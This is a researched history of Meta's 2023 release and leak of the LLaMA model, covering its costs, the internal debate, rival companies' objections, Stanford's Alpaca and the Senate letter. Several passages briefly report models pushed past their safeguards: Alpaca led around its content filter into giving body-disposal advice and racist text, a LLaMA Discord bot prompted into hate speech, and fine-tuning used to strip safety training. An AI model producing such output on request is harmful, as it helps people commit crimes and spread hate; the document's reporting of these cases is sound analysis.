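# Meta's 2023 Decision to Release LLaMA Openly

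## How LLaMA was approved, released to researchers and leaked, January to March 2023

LLaMA is a family of large language models, programs that produce text by predicting one fragment of a word after another. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced it on 24 February 2023. Meta approved only a limited release to researchers, and the general public got LLaMA through a leak. The decision mattered because, unlike earlier downloadable models, LLaMA came close to the best models described in print at the time, and because nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating. That May, Cade Metz and Mike Isaac of The New York Times reported that Meta was giving outsiders the kind of technology that Google and OpenAI had begun to guard, and that rivals called this dangerous. Their headline, "In Battle Over A.I., Meta Decides to Give Away Its Crown Jewels", goes further than what Meta had approved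 early that year.

### Weights, and what their holder can do

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer guesses each next fragment of an enormous body of text and, after each batch of guesses, adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely. The program is ordinary software that a competent team could write itself. Nearly all the computing expense goes into producing the weights, which is why Metz and Isaac singled out "releasing the weights" as the step by which Meta went further than many other open projects.

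Most people who use AI never handle a model's weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through a paid interface, and the model runs on its maker's computers. A model that outsiders can reach only this way is called a closed model. Its maker can read the requests, block some of them, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. OpenAI offered GPT-3 and ChatGPT this way, so it could set filters against violent or sexual content, as The Decoder pointed out when LLaMA leaked.

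Someone who has the weights is free of these restrictions. They can run the model unmonitored on their own machine and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small dataset to change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model for legal work and keep the result to itself, while a fraudster might do so to remove any safeguards its maker had trained into it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, quoted by Nover in *Why Meta opened up*, said that widely available weights bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks".

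In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to applicants it approved, which is called a gated release. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, often under a licence with conditions. Open-source software, strictly defined, is software that anyone may use, change and share for any purpose. Meta and the Times both called LLaMA open source, although its licence forbade commercial use and so did not meet that definition.

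### The model and its price

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (individual weights). The Meta team's main design choice was to make small models and train them for unusually long. Earlier research on getting the best model from a fixed training budget had recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That recommendation ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text may cost more to bring to a given standard, but it costs less each time someone uses it. The team trained its 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and found that it was still improving. This design choice mattered a great deal to what happened in March, because it made the smaller models light enough to run on a single chip.

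The training data was all publicly available, meaning that other researchers could obtain it, not that it was free of copyright. Two-thirds came from CommonCrawl, an archive of web pages, and another 15% from C4, a cleaned-up dataset drawn from the same archive. The rest came from computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

The 13-billion-parameter model, LLaMA-13B, drew the most attention. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than thirteen times as many, but Touvron and colleagues reported that LLaMA-13B beat it on most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. LLaMA-13B scored higher on five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which both models have scores. It won narrowly on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short scene (79.2 against 78.9),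 and by a large margin on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (78.1 against 60.5). On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 46.9 to GPT-3's 43.9.

This did not make LLaMA a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. GPT-3 was nearly three years old by then. On MMLU, the largest LLaMA scored 63.4 and Google's PaLM scored 69.3. Brief fine-tuning raised LLaMA's score to 68.9, but an OpenAI model had already scored 77.4. The team also ran an automatic toxicity test on about 100,000 prompts, and the largest model had the worst scores.

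The team reported training the largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens of text with 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips, each processing about 380 tokens a second. The computing time can be calculated from these figures.

- 2,048 chips × 380 tokens per second ≈ 778,000 tokens per second
- 1.4 trillion tokens ÷ 778,000 per second ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or 20.8 days
- 2,048 chips × 20.8 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.02 million chip-hours

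The paper reports 21 days and 1,022,362 chip-hours, which match the calculation. When LLaMA came out, Rickard listed cloud companies' hourly prices for renting one such chip in *Commoditization of Large Language Models*: $1.50 at Lambda Labs, $2.21 at CoreWeave, $2.68 at Vultr and $4 at Oracle. He guessed that a large customer with a discount could have done the run for $2 million or $3 million.

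That covers one training run with no failures. It leaves out failed runs, experiments, the three smaller models and salaries. Touvron and colleagues estimated that developing the whole family of models took 2,048 chips about five months. In *Could you train a ChatGPT-beating model for $85,000*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) converted this to 7.37 million chip-hours and applied a rule-of-thumb price of one dollar an hour. The same calculation at Rickard's list prices gives a much wider range.

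| Price per chip-hour | Final run of the 65-billion model | Five months of development |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (Willison's rule of thumb) | $1.0 million | $7.4 million |
| $1.50 (Lambda Labs) | $1.5 million | $11.1 million |
| $2.21 (CoreWeave) | $2.3 million | $16.3 million |
| $4.00 (Oracle) | $4.1 million | $29.5 million |

Metz and Isaac wrote that training of this kind typically takes "tens of millions of dollars". That is far too high for the final run of LLaMA but about right for the whole development effort at list prices, though Meta used its own machines and surely paid less. The four final runs used only about a quarter of the five months' chip time. Anyone who obtained the finished weights also benefited from the other three-quarters without paying for it.

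### The argument inside Meta

Two earlier chatbots had gone badly for Meta. BlenderBot, released in August 2022, told users that Donald Trump was still president and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, was "creepy". Galactica, a model for scientists, followed in mid-November. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, according to VentureBeat (2023), and Meta advertised it as able to summarise academic literature and solve maths problems. Users soon found that it would also write a research paper on the history of bears in space. Goldman (2024) recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that it would also cite non-existent papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the public demo down on 17 November, after three days, although The Conversation noted that the model's code stayed available to anyone.

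Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also confidently stated falsehoods, and which became one of the fastest-growing services ever. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, later told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project that people mistook for a product. "If I was to do it today, we would just manage the release," she said.

The main account of the debate that followed is *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever*, by Karen Weise, Cade Metz, Nico Grant and Mike Isaac, which The New York Times published in December 2023. The reporters drew on company documents and interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers. For Meta's private conversations, however, they relied on unnamed sources, whose number varies from scene to scene.

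About six weeks after ChatGPT came out, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, travelled from New York to the company's headquarters in California for a routine management meeting. LeCun was also a professor at New York University and had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In the queue for lunch, he told Zuckerberg that Meta should match OpenAI's technology and build an assistant that could do things on the internet for its users, because otherwise sites such as Facebook and Instagram could become extinct. Zuckerberg, who had spent the previous year on virtual reality, said little. At dinner that evening he returned to the subject and told LeCun, "I think you're right". The Times attributes the dinner exchange to one person familiar with it, so the quote may not be exact.

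LeCun had long argued that Meta should publish its AI work because outside researchers and developers would then improve it faster than Meta could alone. This argument now appealed more to Meta because it was behind in AI. LeCun's researchers in Paris had a model called Genesis that was nearly ready. When they asked for permission to release it as open source, Meta's legal and policy teams resisted. This is the best attested part of the story, because five people described it to The New York Times.

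The objectors pointed to Facebook's seven years of uproar over hate speech and misinformation, and to the pressure it had faced from Congress and the press since the 2016 election. They argued that if Meta published a powerful model and someone used it to do harm, Meta would be blamed. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Zuckerberg that an open-source approach could attract regulators who were already focused on the company, according to two people familiar with her concerns. In the Times's account, the lawyers foresaw misuse but stressed to Zuckerberg the trouble it would bring to Meta.

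Zuckerberg settled the matter at a meeting in late January. Meta would reorganise parts of the company, move hundreds of employees and give executives weekly reports on AI. The Times does not attribute its account of the meeting to any particular source, but Zuckerberg did say in a public Facebook post that Meta would "turbocharge" its AI work. He wanted to release something quickly, and Genesis, which Meta renamed LLaMA, was the closest to ready.

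### The terms of 24 February

The lawyers lost the argument over whether to release LLaMA, but Meta released it cautiously. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company said it was "publicly releasing" the model, but the licence was noncommercial and meant for research. Meta would decide case by case whether to grant access to academics, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. It said these restrictions were "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

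Meta also cited research as its reason for releasing anything at all. It argued that few people outside the big companies could afford to train or run such models, so few could study why they produce bias, toxic text and false statements, and that this hindered work on those faults. Smaller models, it said, would let more people take part.

LeCun caused some confusion about the terms by posting that Meta was releasing "all the models" to researchers under GPL v3, an open-source licence. GPL v3 allows commercial use, so it cannot have applied to the model's weights, which Meta offered for noncommercial research only. It covered the code for running LLaMA, which anyone could get but which was of little use without the weights, and Meta gave those only to approved applicants. Press accounts, including those in the Times, often call both the code and the weights "code", which makes the release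 sound more open than it was and the leak less serious.

When asked why researchers had to fill in a form, LeCun blamed the public's reaction to Galactica in November 2022. He said that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". The lawyers' objections in January may also have influenced the decision to restrict access, but that is only a reasonable guess.

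According to the Times, Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests for access. This restriction on access was weak because each of the researchers could copy the files, and Meta had no technical way to stop a copy from working on someone else's computer.

### The leak

Meta's restrictions on access lasted a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for extremism and hoaxes. A torrent lets users share pieces of a large file directly with one another, so there is no central copy to delete. James Vincent spoke to several researchers for The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* who had downloaded the files and found them genuine. One of them, the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante, had compared the files with Meta's official version and found that they matched. According to Vice's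 *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a big technology company had lost control of a proprietary AI model in this way.

The leak immediately alarmed some safety advocates, but in the first days most people could do little with LLaMA. It was a raw model that continued whatever text it received, and nobody had fine-tuned it to answer questions as ChatGPT does. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the "number one constraint", since most people didn't own a computer that could run the largest version.

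That constraint lasted only days for the smallest version. By 17 March, Willison could point to people running the 7-billion-parameter model on laptops, on a Pixel phone and, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi (a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card). They had stored each weight less precisely, which shrank the model to about 3.9 gigabytes. By then, Stanford researchers had also fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Alpaca, which Willison reckoned anyone could repeat for less than $100. Having the weights let people do this without spending the millions shown in the table above.

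Meta neither confirmed nor denied that the files were real. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that the company believed "the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Guzman (2023) reports in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta also told reporters it would continue its open research.

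Meta meanwhile tried to get the copies taken down. Within days of the leak, Clement Delangue, head of the AI model host Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights and passed on word from the software-hosting site GitHub that Meta had demanded the removal of one user's copy. On 20 March, a contractor called OpSec Online sent GitHub a formal letter on Meta's behalf, *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), about llama-dl, a GitHub project for downloading the model. The contractor called this "unauthorized distribution", claimed copyright in LLaMA, and asked GitHub to act against the account holder as well. The next day GitHub applied the notice to the project's whole network of 403 repositories, because other users had made so many copies and the contractor had alleged that most of them infringed too.

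None of this affected the torrent. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to restrict access to the model "felt a bit like Swiss cheese." Meta was paying a contractor to get the weights back two months before the Times headline about giving away the crown jewels. In February the company had chosen to share the weights with researchers it had vetted, and an anonymous 4chan user made them available to everyone else, though Meta has since received a good deal of both credit and blame for choosing to let LLaMA circulate freely.

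## Meta's case and its rivals' objections in the May 2023 New York Times report

By May 2023, copies of LLaMA had been circulating for more than two months, and Meta was publicly defending openness as a strategy. LeCun told Metz and Isaac that the growing secrecy at Google and OpenAI was a "huge mistake". The reporters wrote that those companies were keeping their methods and software private because they feared that chatbots would spread disinformation, hate speech and other toxic content, and considered unrestricted release dangerous. The full article, which the NZ Herald syndicated, gives Meta much more space than its rivals. LeCun argues his case at length, Google has one short quotation from an executive, and OpenAI declined to comment.

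### LeCun's arguments

"The platform that will win will be the open one," LeCun said. A platform here is software on which other people build their own products, and each new product gives the next developer another reason to choose it. LeCun pointed to the internet, which grew out of standards that anyone could use. Metz and Isaac added Android, the phone operating system that Google gave away to compete with Apple. Android came to run most of the world's smartphones, but Apple kept its system closed and made enormous profits, so it isn't obvious which of them won. The internet is an even looser comparison. A model's weights cost millions of dollars to produce and a better model can displace them within months, whereas an email standard costs little to write and becomes more useful with every person who adopts it. Developers who built on LLaMA gained from one another's tools, but they could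 switch to another model far more easily than anyone could give up email.

LeCun had better evidence that "progress is faster when it is open". On 13 March, ten days after the leak, Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* noted a report that a Pixel 6 phone could run the smallest LLaMA at 26 seconds per token. A day later, someone had cut this to one second on an older phone. A Google engineer's memo that spring reported five tokens a second on a Pixel 6, 130 times as fast as the first report. These reports are informal, so the ratio is rough. Meta did none of this work. Most of the outsiders' work, however, made LLaMA smaller, faster or better at following instructions, which is easier than making a more knowledgeable model. Much of it also relied on leaked weights that Meta was trying to get taken down.

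LeCun also argued, in the reporters' paraphrase, that consumers and governments would refuse to embrace AI unless it was outside the control of companies like Google and Meta. Consumers had already proved him wrong by taking up ChatGPT, a closed product, in large numbers. The argument is stronger for governments. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, later reported that Canada and other countries were promoting "sovereign" AI models, many of them because they worried that the United States and China were fighting for control of the technology. A government that holds a model's weights can keep running it whatever an American company decides. Two years later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, Zuckerberg similarly said that customers want something "that no one is going to take away from them". LeCun's warning against control by "a couple of powerful American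 companies" was awkward because his own American company was deciding case by case who could have LLaMA.

On misuse, LeCun said that small numbers of people could already produce and spread disinformation and hate speech, and that social networks could restrict such material. "You can stop it from being disseminated," he said. This is a serious argument about propaganda, which needs an audience and was never hard to write by comparison. It is weaker for a scam email, which goes to one person, or for instructions for a crime, which the criminal does not need to post. It also assumed that networks like Facebook were good at moderation, although Facebook had faced seven years of public outcry over its poor moderation.

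Sometimes the text appears in public as soon as the model generates it. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, connected LLaMA to the chat service Discord as a bot, and users prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. If so, Meta's vetting did not prevent this misuse.

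### What Meta stood to gain

Metz and Isaac also gave a competitive reason. Meta's tools could entrench the company for the next wave of technology, and keep it from becoming irrelevant, if developers everywhere built on them. Zuckerberg had told investors much the same on Meta's quarterly earnings call on 26 April 2023. *Mark Zuckerberg denied the ‘narrative’ that he’s ditching the metaverse* (Robison, 2023) led its coverage of the call with virtual reality and AI agents, but Zuckerberg also spent several minutes explaining why Meta gives software away.

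He said that most companies training language models had business models that pushed them towards a closed approach. Meta was different because "we're not selling a cloud computing service", he said in Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and the software that goes with it, so they have a reason to keep that software proprietary. Meta made 98% of its revenue that quarter from advertising ($28.1 billion of $28.6 billion), so giving away a language model cost it almost no sales.

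Zuckerberg said Meta would benefit too. "It's way better if the industry standardizes on the basic tools" that Meta uses, he said, because outsiders improve those tools and Meta can adopt the improvements. Wide use can also lower Meta's costs, as it had with Open Compute, a project in which Meta shares designs for data-centre hardware. Other companies' software would also fit more easily with Meta's products. But Meta would open only some "lower level models and tools" and keep much of its product work to itself.

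This argument is more careful than LeCun's because it holds as long as Meta saves more than it gives up, even if open platforms don't beat closed ones. The same reasoning would favour keeping a model closed if Meta could sell it or use it to set its products apart.

### Google's and OpenAI's objections

Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president who helps oversee its AI research, told the Times that the company wanted to "think more carefully about giving away details or open-sourcing code" and asked where that could lead to misuse. In an interview in November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, he had said it would not be responsible for Google to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" (quoted in O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). Google's caution about releasing models is therefore older than its race with OpenAI. An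 analyst told O'Brien that wrong answers are bad for a search engine, so Google had a commercial reason for caution even then.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, all of which Meta had described for LLaMA a few weeks earlier. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. He also told Kahn (2023) that competition mattered more, in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*.

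But Sutskever also argued, on grounds that did not depend on OpenAI's profits, that it makes no sense to open-source AI if it is going to become "extremely, unbelievably potent". He now said "Flat out, we were wrong" about the promise to collaborate freely that OpenAI had made when it began in 2015.

OpenAI forbade malicious uses of GPT-4 and watched for them, Sutskever told Kahn. OpenAI could not have monitored people who had the weights on their own machines. Publishing a weak model may do little harm, but models improve. An industry used to publishing weights would have to stop before it released a really dangerous model, and nobody can be sure in advance which one that will be. Companies that keep their weights private can't solve the problem alone. Fortune (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that other developers would not apply "some of the safety limits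 that we put on".

LeCun did not answer this argument in the Times. He talked about disinformation and hate speech, while Sutskever was mainly worried about future systems far more capable than LLaMA. Sutskever's argument gave little reason to withhold a model as weak as LLaMA. Sutskever also told Vincent that there was "merit" in the view that outside study helps develop safeguards. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic, complained that people could not tell where GPT-4 would fail without knowing its training data. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought that OpenAI's reasons were good and that worries about centralised power were also valid. She said such decisions should not be up to individual companies.

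### Alpaca

The only specific example of harmful output in the Times report came from a system that Stanford researchers had built on LLaMA. Metz and Isaac did not name the system, but it was Alpaca, which Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues released on 13 March (*Alpaca*, 2023). To make LLaMA follow instructions, the team needed thousands of example instructions with good answers, which are expensive to write by hand.

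The team started with 175 human-written instructions and answers and gave samples of them to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model, which generated 52,000 similar examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these for three hours on eight A100 chips, which they said would cost less than $100. At the rental prices Rickard listed, $1.50 to $4 an hour per chip, those 24 chip-hours would cost $36 to $96.

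The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote which. The tasks included writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. This is weak evidence that the two were equally good, because the judges had built Alpaca, they tested only single exchanges, and 179 comparisons leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Taori and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary and acknowledged that it might be too small and narrow.

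Two months later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined the method more thoroughly, fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Paid raters again judged the imitations competitive with ChatGPT. But more targeted tests found that the imitations had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training examples barely covered. They had picked up ChatGPT's style without its accuracy. Tatsunori Hashimoto, the Stanford professor who led the Alpaca project, had already suspected this. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), he said that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck". The $600 spent on Alpaca mostly trained LLaMA in how to answer, while its knowledge came from Meta's far more expensive training.

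Alpaca wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which had moved its capital to Dodoma decades earlier, and it could write fluent misinformation. The team put a public demo online with a content filter from OpenAI and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that helps others recognise a model's text. Even so, Stanford researcher Moussa Doumbouya soon got Alpaca to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught, according to screenshots the Times saw. It also produced racist text, including comments supporting Adolf Hitler's views. In a private chat with other researchers, Doumbouya compared public release to "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store".

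Stanford took the demo down on 21 March, eight days after the release. Hashimoto told the Times that the team had become "increasingly concerned about misuse potential beyond a research setting". The project's page cites hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and adds that the demo had mostly served its purpose. TechSpot's *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns* and Gizmodo also listed false answers as a reason, and AI Business' *That Was Fast* put them in its headline. Stanford's statement doesn't mention false answers, and the team had described them as a common failure on the day of release, so they probably weren't why it took the demo down. Poor filters and fear of misuse are much the same worry, but cost is a separate reason, which the Times left out.

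The Times also did not mention that Alpaca's training data and code stayed online, or that the team had released a "weight diff", a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. According to Featherless AI's *tatsu-lab/alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023), the team published it on 13 April. Anyone with LLaMA's weights could combine them with the diff and run Alpaca without the demo's filter. Publishing only the diff avoided redistributing Meta's weights, but anyone could get those from the torrent. In the project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the team warned that it had "not yet fine-tuned the Alpaca model to be safe and harmless".

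Taori and colleagues had reasonably argued in March that the recipe was so simple that publishing the weights as well would add little risk. But Stanford was then withdrawing a filtered chatbot from the general public and giving an unfiltered one to people with some technical skill. Readers who knew only of the withdrawal would have thought Stanford was more alarmed by open weights than it was.

### The Google memo

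Cheap projects like Alpaca also worried people at Google for commercial reasons. On 4 May the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked internal Google memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's phrase, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) identified the memo's author as Luke Sernau and said he circulated it in early April. The memo's timeline runs to 15 April, so either the early April date is slightly off or someone updated the text.

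Sernau's argument relied on a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning may adjust every weight in a model, but LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For example, if part of a model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can express the change to it as the product of a 4,096 by 8 table and an 8 by 4,096 table. These two tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer. Sernau put the cost of such a correction at about $100 for popular model sizes. People can stack these corrections, so many outsiders' improvements accumulate on the same model, while a company that retrains a giant model from scratch throws away what people have added to the old one.

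Sernau concluded that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He thought customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He called Meta "the one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its design for free, and he compared this to what Google had gained from Android and Chrome. Zuckerberg described the same benefit to investors.

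The memo's weak point is the claim that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Sernau relied partly on human preferences, such as a test in which people chose the open model 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT 51.7%, but *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* found that raters can miss large differences in accuracy. Most of the projects in the memo's timeline also began with LLaMA. Adapting a model had become cheap, but training a good one from scratch was still expensive, so companies that could afford to do so still had an advantage. SemiAnalysis said it disagreed with the memo. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, believed the memo was genuine but also said he disagreed with it, according to *That Google memo about having “no moat” in AI was real*.

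Metz and Isaac reported Sernau's warning that Google and OpenAI could lose their lead, but not his proposal that Google publish the weights of some small models. He thought tight control did not improve safety, because anyone with bad intentions could use a free model instead. The memo is poor evidence that Google used safety to hide commercial fear, since it records the commercial fear of one engineer who wanted more openness.

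The timing of Google's restrictions is better evidence of its motives. Google was already limiting access to its models before ChatGPT, but it restricted research papers only afterwards. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, told staff to hold off sharing their work, according to the Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Researchers could publish only after Google had been able to use their findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Research papers are much more useful to a rival laboratory than to a fraudster, so the restriction on papers looks mainly commercial. The motive for limiting access to models is harder to judge, since caution protected both the public and Google's search business.

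Meta's motives are just as mixed. LeCun had argued for publishing long before it suited the company, but Zuckerberg took up the idea when Meta was behind and had no model to sell. In the spring of 2023 each company's stated principles matched its commercial interests, which is a reason to doubt that any of them would stick to those principles if its interests changed. This doesn't show whose arguments were right, because Sutskever's point about future models and LeCun's about concentrated power would be just as good coming from someone with nothing to sell.

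### What the Times left out

The Times called LLaMA open source right after explaining that Meta vetted the people who downloaded it. Zuckerberg had been more exact in April, when he told investors that Meta had released the model "to researchers". The difference matters because the rivals were objecting to what the reporters called an "unfettered" approach, which Meta had not approved. The article does not make clear whether critics blamed Meta for its policy or for failing to enforce it.

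The New York Times report also includes a narrow range of critics. It says that "many in the tech industry" thought Meta had set a dangerous precedent, but names none of them. The people it names as worried about misuse worked at Google or Stanford, and it includes nobody from an outside safety organisation. This makes a question of public risk look largely like a dispute between competitors, and makes the risk easier to dismiss.

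The article also does not mention any disagreement inside Meta, so readers in May saw a confident company facing its rivals and had no way of knowing that its lawyers and policy staff had resisted the release. Metz and Isaac may not have known this yet either, since they helped to reveal it in the Times that December.

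## Safety critics, the Senate letter and the decision to release Llama 2, March to September 2023

People outside the AI companies had been objecting to LLaMA since it leaked. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, posted "get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attacks", as Goldman recounts. Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or money, usually by posing as someone they trust. The crime already existed, but a language model could make it cheaper and more convincing.

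The wider safety objection is that a developer cannot recall published weights or see what people do with them. It can release a safer version later, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. Outsiders can also undo safety training, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later Open Philanthropy, one of the biggest funders of AI safety work, did not oppose open language models as such. But in Goldman's 2024 article he said, "I don't think it's appropriate to keep releasing ever more powerful versions." Ladish had objected to the spread of one model, while Moskovitz objected to releasing each new one, which is close to what Sutskever had argued at OpenAI.

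### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Zuckerberg about the "leak" of LLaMA (the quotation marks are theirs). Altman had testified before the subcommittee three weeks earlier and agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. Hawley's office mentioned that hearing in its press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

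The senators conceded a good deal to Meta's side in their letter, which Senator Hawley's office (2023) published in full. They wrote that access to a full model allows research and testing that are harder with closed systems such as GPT-4, and that a larger community can find and fix more weaknesses. They also worried that concentrating AI expertise "threatens to further entrench incumbent tech firms".

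They nonetheless thought that, for now, companies could update and control centralised models better than open ones. They acknowledged that people had also misused ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud, but said LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors".

The senators' main charge was that Meta appeared to have "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment in advance of release". They pointed out that the documents Meta published with LLaMA contained little about preventing abuse beyond measurements of bias. They also said Meta "should have known" that the model would spread, which is hard to dispute because Meta had given copyable files to thousands of people. The charge about risk assessment is harder to judge from outside. Meta's lawyers and policy staff had argued about misuse in January, but those arguments did not amount to a risk assessment, and much of the discussion was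 about whether Meta would be blamed.

The senators compared how the two companies' models responded to a request for a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needs money to get out of trouble. The senators said that ChatGPT refused to write it and LLaMA complied. The comparison was a little unfair because LLaMA was a raw model with no training to refuse requests, and a competent fraudster can write such a note unaided. But it did show that Meta had left adding safeguards to whoever used the model.

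The letter has some mistakes. The senators wrote that pornographic deepfakes (faked videos or images of real people) feature women "96% of the time", but in the headline they cited, 96% is the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic. They also called the release "unrestrained and permissive", although Meta had approved each recipient.

The senators asked nine questions, several with many parts, and wanted answers by 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done since the leak to track misuse, including fraud aimed at users of its own platforms. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through an interface or on Meta's own machines. Either option would have kept the weights under Meta's control but limited how much of the model researchers could study and alter. The sixth question, the most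 far-reaching, was whether Meta had any policy on when a model is too capable to release.

Zuckerberg declined VentureBeat's request for comment on the letter. At a company meeting that week, he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research". Meta gave a fuller public response on safety testing when it released its next model in July.

### "Politics of intimidation"

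Several supporters of open-source AI saw the letter as a threat. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "the politics of intimidation". He told VentureBeat that the senators had not threatened to regulate Meta, but that the letter carried an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to pressure the companies that host open models next, and so to regulate open source without passing a law.

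This view has some merit. The senators reminded Zuckerberg that Congress was considering legislation and that Meta was under a consent decree, a binding settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. But senators routinely send companies questions, and these two had written a long paragraph praising open source. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, went further and said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now", but the timing of Altman's testimony is weak evidence for that.

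Vipul Ved Prakash, co-founder of Together, a company building open models, attacked the letter's substance. Prakash, who had helped create a widely used anti-spam system, said spammers would not use LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to write spam. That is plausible for identical messages sent to millions of people, but Ladish had warned of personalised messages, which take a person time to write and which a model could produce in bulk.

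### Marginal risk

Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, gave a better defence of the release. He told VentureBeat that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam, but he did not consider its release "an unacceptable risk". The largest closed models were more capable, and LLaMA was not dramatically bigger than existing open models. An institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered better than LLaMA. He concluded that withholding LLaMA would have made little difference to the spread of language models.

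Manning's argument was about marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people could already do with other tools. Suppose 100 gangs run a certain scam by hand, and a free language model brings in ten more. The marginal harm is whatever the ten new gangs do, plus any extra damage the original 100 can now do. This is the right comparison for deciding on a release, because a model can be dangerous in general and still add almost no harm.

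But the answer depends heavily on the starting point. Falcon was new in June, so it could not have made LLaMA redundant in February. The older open model that Manning mentioned had 20 billion parameters, less than a third as many as the largest LLaMA. LLaMA was also stronger than its size suggested because it had been trained for unusually long. The senators had reasonable grounds for calling LLaMA "a significant increase in the sophistication" of the models available to the public.

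If each developer compares its new model only with the last one anyone published, every release can seem to add little risk while the total risk keeps growing. Moskovitz's objection to "ever more powerful versions" is about that total, so a low marginal risk for any single model does not answer it.

### The second debate inside Meta

While critics worried about the leak, developers were asking Meta for more. LeCun told Goldman that the demand had surprised him and other leaders. Businesses wanted a model they could control. A health-care company, for instance, could manage the data behind it and so comply with American privacy law. Requests went directly to Zuckerberg, LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. LeCun remembered people telling them that LLaMA could "create an entire industry, like a new internet".

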